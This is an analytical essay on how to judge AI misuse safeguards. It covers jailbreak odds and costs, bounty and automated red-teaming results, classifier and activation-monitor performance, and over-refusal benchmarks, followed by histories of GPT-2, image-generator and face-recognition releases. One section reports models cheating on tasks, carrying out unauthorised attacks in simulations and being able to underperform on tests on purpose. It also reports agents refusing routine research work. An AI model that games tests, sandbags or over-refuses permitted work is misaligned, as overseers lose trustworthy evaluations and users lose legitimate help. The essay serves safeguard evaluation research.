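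Developers usually ban an account only after repeated flags, because closing 100,000 accounts would hurt the business far more than sending 100,000 people to a weaker model for one answer. Suppose a harmless user makes 1,000 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag. The user would have a 39% chance of being banned if one flag were enough, but only about a one in 6,000 chance if it took five. In practice, false flags fall more heavily on people whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's, so even a lenient rule can shut some of them out.

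### What happens when attackers keep trying

If each attempt to get past the safeguards independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can keep trying without consequences.

If the developer bans an account after five failed attempts, the chance that an attacker with one account gets through falls to 4.9%, and the attacker would need 20 accounts to bring it back to 63%.

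Detection can help even when it is unreliable. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are banned has a s / (s + (1 − s)d) chance of success. If s is 1%, that chance is about 9% when d is 10% and about 2% when d is 50%. But these figures are for a single account. With ten accounts and d at 10%, the chance rises to 62%. The effectiveness of bans therefore depends on how hard identity checks make it to get a new account, which is why Clymer and colleagues test those checks separately.

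Real attempts are not independent. A request that failed once will probably fail again if the attacker repeats it exactly, which favours the defender. But a skilled attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. A single success may also be of little use, because an attacker who needs dozens of answers has to get past the safeguards for each one and risk detection each time, unless the success was a universal jailbreak.

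### What different testers can find

A bug bounty pays members of the public to report weaknesses. It attracts many people with different ideas, and a developer can keep it running as long as the model is available. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have supported such programmes as a way to keep safeguards effective after release.

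But outsiders learn little from a bounty's results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements and grade the severity of findings by unpublished rules. If a developer announces that its bounty produced no universal jailbreak, outsiders cannot check whether it gave a serious report a low severity grade.

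Expert red-teaming shows how much effort a capable attacker needs. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. An expert took 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse. Breaking those of another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

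The time experts need to break a model's safeguards can vary widely with the type of harm. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. A single figure for the model's safeguards would not show this difference. Expert tests are also expensive, so they involve few people, and the results depend on who they are.

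Automated testing can cover far more combinations of attacks than people can, and under identical conditions for every model. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models this way, using 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had put together from the same building blocks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Of the experts' 500 attacks, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

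Automated testing covers only the kinds of attack its designers include. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, though these can be more powerful. In February 2026 AISI announced its own automated method, which had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Why finding nothing proves little

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier system that Anthropic built for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers in a bounty programme attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate higher than about one per 580 hours. A popular model can easily attract 10,000 hours of attacks in its first week, equivalent to a thousand people working ten hours each,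 and attackers as skilled as the testers could still find as many as 17 universal jailbreaks in that time.

FAR.AI's findings of zero successful attacks have the same weakness. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations of their building blocks, so if their sample was representative, up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. They therefore give only a lower bound on the cost of breaking the two stronger models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and puts that lower bound at $14,000.

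Later events showed that the caution was justified. FAR.AI published its results on 29 July 2026. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Similarly, the bounty testers had sent 569,000 queries to an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all the target questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote.

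The time testers spend without breaking a system is still useful evidence, because a system that withstands 1,736 hours of testing is very probably harder to break than one that fails in 10 minutes.

### What recent tests show about classifiers

Classifiers have improved quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts on an Anthropic model from 86% to under 5%. Cunningham and colleagues report that this version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computing costs by 23%. They compared four later designs, counting a breach as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, each in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

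| Design | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

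The clearest gain is that the final version needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier, because its lightweight first stage passes on only 5.5% of traffic. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker than it appears in the table. There was only one breach in 198,000 queries, so the true breach rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is worse than the oldest design's measured rate. All of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

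Cyber misuse is harder to monitor because an AI agent may work for hours and mix harmless steps with harmful ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity as it works. The monitor cut the share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged, compared with 77 without the monitor. A monitor that runs continuously also has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long session. On isolated requests, classifiers based on language models did better than the monitor at low false-alarm rates.

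Studies of over-blocking find large differences between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 models the same biological research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at separating dangerous requests from legitimate ones but ranked only seventh for overall refusals, so a high refusal rate was not a sign of good judgement. FAR.AI later found the newer Grok 4.5 the easiest to break of the four models it tested. Telling openly dangerous questions from harmless ones is evidently a different skill from resisting users who disguise their requests.

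*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026), which covers 52 models, is more encouraging about the trade-off. The non-profit SecureBio had 15 experts write 542 prompts, some that models should refuse and some that they should answer. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts and the least cautious refused under 10%, yet almost every model answered almost every harmless one. Most mistaken refusals were of borderline questions. But *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which gave AI agents whole research tasks, found that they refused a significant amount of routine work and missed many concealed dangers. The agents responded more to alarming words than to the underlying biology. Tests that use single questions may therefore understate how much safeguards hinder working scientists.

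These results can go out of date quickly. In the three months SecureBio spent finishing its study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. A developer can change its safeguards without changing the model's name, so a test passed at release may be a poor guide to the service a few months later. Different customers may also get different safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends judging adequacy separately for each major way a developer offers a model.

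### Three standards for "adequate"

Some testers and developers judge safeguards by whether anyone knows of a universal jailbreak. An advantage of this test is that a single demonstration is enough to fail it. If applied strictly, however, it would have blocked the release of every system that AISI had tested by the end of 2025. It also gives developers a reason not to search hard for jailbreaks, and the result depends on whose knowledge counts, since bounty participants cannot speak freely.

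Testers also disagree on what a universal jailbreak is. FAR.AI requires success on more than 75% of requests in one area, Cunningham and colleagues require useful answers to all eight of their questions, and Clymer and colleagues require the same answers that unrestricted access would give. An attack could therefore count as universal for one tester but not another. To use this standard fairly, outsiders would need a shared definition, a minimum amount of independent testing and a public record of what the testers found. Anthropic and several partners have published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which would help with the definition.

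A standard based on the attacker's costs assumes that every safeguard can be broken and requires that breaking it be expensive enough. FAR.AI favours this standard because it allows comparison between companies. The evidence has to include a realistic estimate of what the attacker can spend. Clymer and colleagues' novice has up to $30,000, about twice FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of breaking the safeguards of the two strongest models tested so far. The real cost could be much higher than that bound, but the tests do not rule out that such a novice could afford it. Once somebody shares a jailbreak, the cost also falls to almost nothing for everyone else, so a cost standard needs evidence about how quickly the developer notices and fixes jailbreaks.

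FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard, under which a model must resist known and easily discovered attacks that other companies already defend against. Failure is strong evidence that the safeguards are inadequate, because better ones are already in use. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that a pass is much weaker evidence that they are adequate. A developer could therefore use the standard to determine that it must keep withholding a model, but not that the model is ready for release.

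Added risk is the measure closest to what people care about. The industry-backed Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' biological thresholds typically depend on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise "compared to other available resources". To apply this standard, a developer needs to know how often people attempt the harm, how often they succeed without the model, and how much the safeguarded model helps them. Controlled trials can measure part of the third, but nobody can measure the first two well for attacks that have hardly ever happened. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

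Whether safeguards are judged adequate can also depend on which models are used for comparison. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, and even the open-weight model that refused most often rejected fewer than half of SecureBio's dangerous prompts. A slightly better closed model may therefore add little risk compared with open-weight models, even if its safeguards are weak. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they give defenders more time.

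The three standards are related. In Clymer and colleagues' model, the attacker's effort is E(r), a universal jailbreak stops that effort from rising with each request, and the model's output is added risk. Moving from jailbreaks to effort to added risk gives a more relevant measure but requires more guesswork. A workable release condition would probably set a minimum level of attacker effort, which testers can measure, and use an estimate of added risk to explain why that level is high enough.

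### A model that resists misuse can still misbehave

All these tests assume that the danger comes from the user, so a model could pass them all and still be misaligned. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, but METR caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. To detect such behaviour, testers have to give a model long, realistic tasks with no attacker present and watch what it does.

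A model's misbehaviour can also make misuse tests unreliable. Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires the model to behave the same way in testing as in use. In 2025 they defended this assumption partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. AISI has since shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to, though by December 2025 it had not found one doing so unprompted. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating to get a better score is different from hiding a dangerous ability, but a developer writing such a safety case now would need new evidence that its model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

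## GPT-2 and image generators: withheld until others caught up

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a language model that had no safeguards to test. Nobody had trained it to refuse requests, and no classifier checked its output. Releasing it would have meant publishing the weights, after which OpenAI could not have enforced any limits on its use. Whatever made GPT-2 safe enough to release would therefore have to come from outside the model, perhaps from better detectors of machine-written text or evidence that few people wanted to misuse it.

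### An experiment without a release condition

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a few lines of text in fairly coherent prose for a page or more. About half its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. On 14 February OpenAI published the smallest of four versions and withheld the other three, along with the training code and the dataset.

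OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It did not say what would have to change before it released the model. It promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and called the decision an experiment that it was "not sure" was right. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could publish one like it at first, and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

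*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, reports other motives, drawing on interviews with OpenAI staff, who are identified by pseudonyms. One senior member remembered people telling him not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. He also said withholding it was partly "a symbolic thing". Progress was fast, and OpenAI wanted the field to start changing its publication habits before models became dangerous enough for those habits to matter. Staff were also worried about Google. In January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned long, realistic articles as a possible use of a related model, and OpenAI expected Google to publish its work in the normal way.

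A symbolic decision to withhold a model is hard to tie to a release condition. The announcement sets the precedent whatever the model can do, so no later test of the model could show that it was time to release it.

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). According to Shevlane, a lab that withholds a model can hardly avoid this suspicion, because it has to justify the decision by claiming that the model can do something new and risky. Other researchers hear this as a claim to a breakthrough, but AI usually advances in small steps. One researcher noted on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best model by 0.8 on a measure of word prediction and joked, "So it's dangerous now". But OpenAI was worried about the quality of GPT-2's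 text, which Shevlane considers new even though the methods were not.

### Four releases in nine months

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about going further |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It would discuss its strategy publicly in six months |
| May | 355 million | It hoped research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish larger models |
| August | 774 million | It planned to publish the full model in a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse changed this |
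| November | 1,558 million | Nothing was left to withhold |

(OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the same models, such as 117 million for the smallest.)

OpenAI seemed in February to be announcing a partial release, but in May it described a staged one, in which it would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners working on AI and security.

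OpenAI said the factors it considered before publishing the 355-million-parameter version included how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help this took, what misuse it had seen or could infer, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar. It believed many groups could already train an equally capable model. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor or what finding would have stopped the release.

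In February OpenAI was withholding the full model and had no plan to publish it. By August it intended to publish unless something went wrong, which made the last stage closer to an ordinary test period than to conditional non-release. Meanwhile, four outside institutions were studying the model. Cornell University was measuring how readily people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was looking at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon was testing for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether detectors still worked after someone had retrained the model on specialised text.

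### The evidence behind the final release

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it cited the Cornell results first. People had rated the credibility of text from the three larger models, giving the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the gain of only 0.19 points between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. About 200 people rated each model, and the difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, according to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

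OpenAI had treated similar evidence differently in August. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it generally more cautious. In November it compared the full model with the 774-million-parameter version it had already published, and found little increase. Compared with the 355-million-parameter version, the last one released before August, the increase would have been 0.84 points. Each stage of a staged release raises the baseline for the next, so increases that look small at each stage can add up to a large one.

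The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist material and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Automated detectors had low accuracy on this text, though the researchers thought the detectors could still give experts reasonable grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI had also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August it had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The base-rate fallacy explains why. If one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, a detector with 95% accuracy is right about only one in six of the posts it flags, compared with about nine in ten at 99.9%. In November OpenAI accepted that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone, and said people would also need to use their own judgement and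 information such as where a post came from.

Finally, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 to help with spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases. This was weak evidence about the full model, because few people outside OpenAI and its partners had been able to use it. The evidence was also inconclusive about the smaller versions, because people could run them unobserved, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

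OpenAI had not made any of these results a condition of release beforehand. In May it had identified detection and misuse as important, and in August it had said that its partners' findings could change the plan, but it never said which findings would. Its 99.9% accuracy figure was the closest it came to a standard that outsiders could have checked. If OpenAI had made that accuracy a release condition, it would have had to keep withholding the full model in November. Instead, it gave the poor state of detection as a reason to publish, since other researchers could use the model to improve their detectors. It admitted that publishing its own detector would also help people evade it.

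### Who caught up, and when

In August 2019, about six months into the nearly nine months that OpenAI withheld the full model, two graduates of Brown University published their own version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say they had no previous experience of language modelling. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended, as OpenAI had, and adapted code from another project. They put the cost of the computing at about $50,000. Google, which OpenAI had expected to publish first, provided the computing free. On most standard datasets, the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

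Other groups could have published sooner. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He then withheld it, apparently because someone had persuaded him. In *Addendum*, a note on his model's quality, he conceded that the model was imperfect but worried that releasing it would save someone else much of the computing needed to build a better one. He also thought that releasing it would undermine his argument for restraint.

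The Brown graduates adapted the code for Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built in about two months to write and detect fake news. Like OpenAI, the Grover team held back its largest model, but it published the training code. It gave the model to researchers who asked by email, and the lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked them by searching for their names on Google. In September the team published the largest model, on the grounds that several similar ones were already public.

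Shevlane estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2, and calls the staged release a partial success. That seems fair. The delay was longer than sceptics had predicted (one New York University professor had thought a single person with enough computing power could build such a model in a month or two), but it depended on restraint by people who had no obligation to OpenAI. Some of them, including Zellers, did not share its view of the risk, and a release by one group was enough to end the delay.

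The replication probably did not cause OpenAI to release the full model. OpenAI had already announced that it planned to do so within a few months when it released the 774-million-parameter version, and Gokaslan and Cohen's account was written after that release, which it mentions. Others published larger models during the autumn, but OpenAI still waited until November because, it wrote, it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Rivals did have a less direct influence. OpenAI had cited likely replication as one reason for publishing the 355-million version in May, and by November withholding the last model could no longer keep the capability from anyone with a modest budget.

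### Did withholding slow the defenders?

Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown graduates, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He reasoned that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by the same models. Zellers agreed, telling Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it". He thought that if researchers could not study the large models, they would have no defense when an adversary built one.

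OpenAI's results support half of this argument. Its detectors became more accurate and more robust when it trained them on text from larger models, so researchers who had seen only the small models' output would have been at a disadvantage. But OpenAI had dealt with much of that problem in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each of the four model sizes for each of two ways of generating text, which let researchers train a detector on the full model's output without having the model. OpenAI also built the detector that reached 95% from RoBERTa, a different language model with at most 355 million parameters, which counts against Cohen's claim that the best detector is the generator itself.

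However, a collection of samples could not show what GPT-2 would write after someone retrained it. Researchers needed the weights for that, and only OpenAI's partners had them. Withholding the weights therefore slowed some defensive work, mainly on the kind of misuse the Middlebury Institute was studying. Nobody measured how much it slowed this work, so Cohen's comparison with replication remains a judgement.

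Defenders of the staged release emphasized the habits it might create more than the danger of GPT-2. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that included OpenAI, called it "a useful experiment" that showed how many subtle decisions careful publication requires. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it did little good in this case because the work was so easy to copy, but might be valuable as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but doubted that it needed so much fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

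This reply is harder to test than Cohen's argument, but the precedent had some effect within months, since Hugging Face, the Grover team and Leahy all held models back. It was less useful as a guide to when a developer should stop withholding a model, because OpenAI never explained what would have made it decide differently.

In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution", and linked this to an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had helped plan the release, replied that the caution was not based on that belief. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step", which was what the company now recommended under the name of iterative deployment. He worried that OpenAI was setting a standard under which slowing a release would require overwhelming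 evidence of imminent danger.

Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff support Brundage's account of the motive, because those interviewed expected rapid but continuous progress and wanted to practise for it. Brundage's description of the release itself fits the period from May onward better than February, when OpenAI had announced no further steps.

In 2024, Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

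### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, as a hosted service and kept the weights, instead of repeating the GPT-2 experiment. It took the same approach to DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. This time OpenAI had safeguards to improve while it withheld the model, but rivals still overtook it.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
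| 6 April | OpenAI presents DALL-E 2 and opens it to a small group of testers |
| 18 May | OpenAI plans to admit up to 1,000 more people a week |
| 23 May | Google presents its image generator Imagen and withholds it |
| 20 July | OpenAI begins inviting a million people from its waiting list |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| 19 September | OpenAI lets users upload and edit pictures of faces |
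| 28 September | OpenAI abolishes the waiting list |
| 2 November | Google announces a very limited public demonstration of Imagen |

OpenAI had removed explicit sexual and violent pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, and it filtered what users typed and uploaded. It was particularly strict about faces because it feared that people would make deceptive pictures of real individuals, and it asked the first users not to share lifelike images of faces. When it opened the service more widely in July, it still rejected uploads that contained realistic faces and blocked attempts to depict public figures. It presented the gradual opening as a way to learn from use. In May it reported that its checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations. As with GPT-2, it did not say how low the figure had to be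 before it widened access.

Google's researchers said they withheld Imagen because people might misuse it and because they had trained it partly on large collections of web images that nobody had properly checked, which contained pornography, racist material and harmful stereotypes. Their early tests suggested that Imagen had absorbed some of this, including a tendency to show people with lighter skin. This fault would be present even if every user had good intentions. The researchers made further safeguards a condition of public release, but did not specify the safeguards, how well these had to work, or a date.

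Stability AI, a London start-up, took the opposite view and planned to make an image generator available to everyone. The weights leaked before the planned publication, which Solaiman cites as a reason for developers to guard against leaks during a staged release. The official version came with a filter for sexual images and a licence that prohibited harmful uses. Users could turn off the filter by changing a little code on their own computers, and Stability had no practical way to enforce the licence.

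Stable Diffusion was released about four and a half months after OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 and three months after Google presented Imagen. It did not match Imagen in every respect, but it could make lifelike pictures of people, including named people whom OpenAI's filters would have blocked. The delay was similar to GPT-2's, and close to SecureBio's estimate that open-weight language models now trail closed ones by four months.

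### Did the open release change the other firms' minds?

OpenAI lifted its ban on uploading faces 28 days after Stability published its weights, and dropped the waiting list nine days after that. It may have relaxed these restrictions because they no longer protected anyone, or because it was losing customers to a free alternative.

OpenAI, however, attributed the changes to improved filters against sexual, violent and political content and to new ways of detecting and stopping misuse, which it said now let it allow harmless uses such as editing family photographs. Its announcement did not mention Stable Diffusion. It still forbade users to upload pictures of people without the consent of those pictured.

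The earlier dates also weaken the case that Stability's release caused the change. OpenAI had gone from a small group of testers to a million invitations before 22 August, so it might have ended the waiting list even without Stability's release. It also already had a competitor in Midjourney, another hosted image generator, which had opened to the public in July. The new rule on faces looks more like a reaction, because OpenAI had kept its restriction through the July expansion and relaxed it within a month of Stability's release. But a safety team that had been working on better detection since the spring could have finished at about the same time.

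An outsider would need to know how well OpenAI's detection system worked in July and in September, and what level of performance the company had been waiting for, to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI published neither when it changed the rule. If it had said in April that it would allow faces once its filters caught, say, 99% of a fixed set of attempted deepfakes, a published result in September would have settled the question, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

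Google faced the same open release as OpenAI but moved much more slowly. In November it announced that users of its AI Test Kitchen app would be able to generate imaginary cities and cartoon monsters with Imagen, using a restricted choice of words. It began offering the model to selected cloud customers in May 2023, nearly nine months after Stable Diffusion came out. An open rival was evidently not enough to make a cautious developer drop its restrictions within weeks. But OpenAI, unlike Google, had a popular image service to defend at the time, so competition may still have influenced its decision.

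### What people did with the open models

The harm that OpenAI and Google had feared did occur, mostly beyond their control. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that users of a single dark web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that almost 3,000 broke British law. Offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline, where no company could detect what they were doing.

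Two months later, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to web images used to train versions of Stable Diffusion, included more than 1,000 known images of child abuse. Google had therefore been right to complain about the danger of unchecked training data, which a filter on users' requests would not have removed.

Stability tightened its safeguards for version 2.0, in November 2022, by removing most sexual images from the training data, which made the new model worse at producing them. Many users complained and kept using the earlier versions, which they already had on their computers.

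These findings show that the safeguards OpenAI spent the summer improving protected people only from users of DALL-E 2. Someone who wanted a picture that OpenAI would have refused no longer needed a jailbreak, because an unfiltered generator was free to download. The findings do not show how much of the abuse Stability could have prevented by waiting, because the methods and training data were public and another group might have published a similar model within months, as happened with GPT-2.

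## Face recognition and voice cloning: conditions that depended on other people

OpenAI could work on the filters that would let it lift its restrictions on DALL-E 2. Other developers have waited for changes that only other people could make, such as passing a law on police use of face recognition or ending the use of voice to identify bank customers. Outsiders can check some of these conditions fairly easily, such as whether a law has passed. But the developer can do little except lobby for the change, so a temporary restriction may last for years without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

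### What four companies promised about face recognition

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists. A phone does this to check that the person unlocking it is its owner. Police can use the same method to identify a stranger by comparing a crime scene photograph with thousands of mugshots. The software makes mistakes, and Biometric Update reported that by 2021 critics were blaming it for several wrongful arrests in the United States.

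In December 2018 Google wrote that its cloud business had "chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs before working through important technology ...". Such APIs would let customers build facial recognition into their own software. Google did not list the questions, so nobody outside the company could have known when it had worked through them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that Google also did not say whether it would ever sell the technology to police or armed forces.

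Three more companies made statements within four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June the chief executive of IBM (2020) wrote to members of Congress that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He called for "a national dialogue on whether and how" police should use facial recognition. IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, according to *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020). The letter set no conditions for bringing the product back, so IBM was leaving the business rather than pausing sales.

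Amazon followed on 10 June with "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology," announced in a post quoted by Computer Weekly. It hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. Organisations that search for trafficked and missing children could keep using Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service.

A day later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the clearest release condition of the four. "We will not sell facial recognition to police departments in the U.S.," he said, "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that Microsoft was not supplying any US police department at the time, so the promise meant giving up future sales but no existing customers.

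Microsoft's condition was a national law "grounded in human rights". Anyone can check whether a law exists, but whether it fits that description is a matter of opinion, and Microsoft kept that judgement for itself. Amazon set a firm date but no condition, because it did not say what it would do if the year ended without a law.

### The law did not come

By May 2021 Congress had not passed a law on police face recognition and did not appear close to doing so, though some states and cities had passed bans or restrictions. There is no sign that it has passed one since. Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021) and declined to explain why. Amazon could have let the moratorium lapse, so the extension is some evidence that it meant what it had said. But the extension also removed the end date,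 which was the only part of the promise that outsiders could have held Amazon to.

None of the companies appears to have announced an end to its restriction, but several have made sales that comply with their promises only if those promises are read narrowly.

Amazon's 2020 statement covered police use of its "facial-recognition technology" without qualification. Biometric Update reported in June 2024 that Amazon now said it did not let police use Rekognition's face comparison feature. The narrower wording matters because Rekognition can also search images for objects such as weapons. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project with Rekognition, and Amazon defended the sale. Charles Forrest, a former employee, has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold face recognition to police in the United Kingdom. Amazon says it has kept its word. The 2020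 statement did not name a country, so even proof of the UK sale might not settle whether Amazon broke its promise.

In 2023, IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officers. The company argued that this was not the "general purpose" software it had given up. In 2019, Google made an exception for approved media companies, letting them use its software to recognise celebrities. Its ordinary image service detects that a picture contains a face but does not identify the person.

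Microsoft has instead extended its restriction. In 2024 it barred US police from using the OpenAI models on its cloud service for face recognition. Its original promise left a gap, because Smith mentioned police departments but not federal agencies. A week after the promise, the American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

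### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Smith conceded in June 2020 that the three companies' decisions would achieve less if others did not follow, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, did not follow, and it was already selling a more powerful tool. It had copied pictures of people from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other websites. A police officer could upload a photograph of a stranger and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they had appeared. In January 2020, five months before the moratoria, the *New York Times* reported that Clearview had about three billion images and that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its tool in the previous year.

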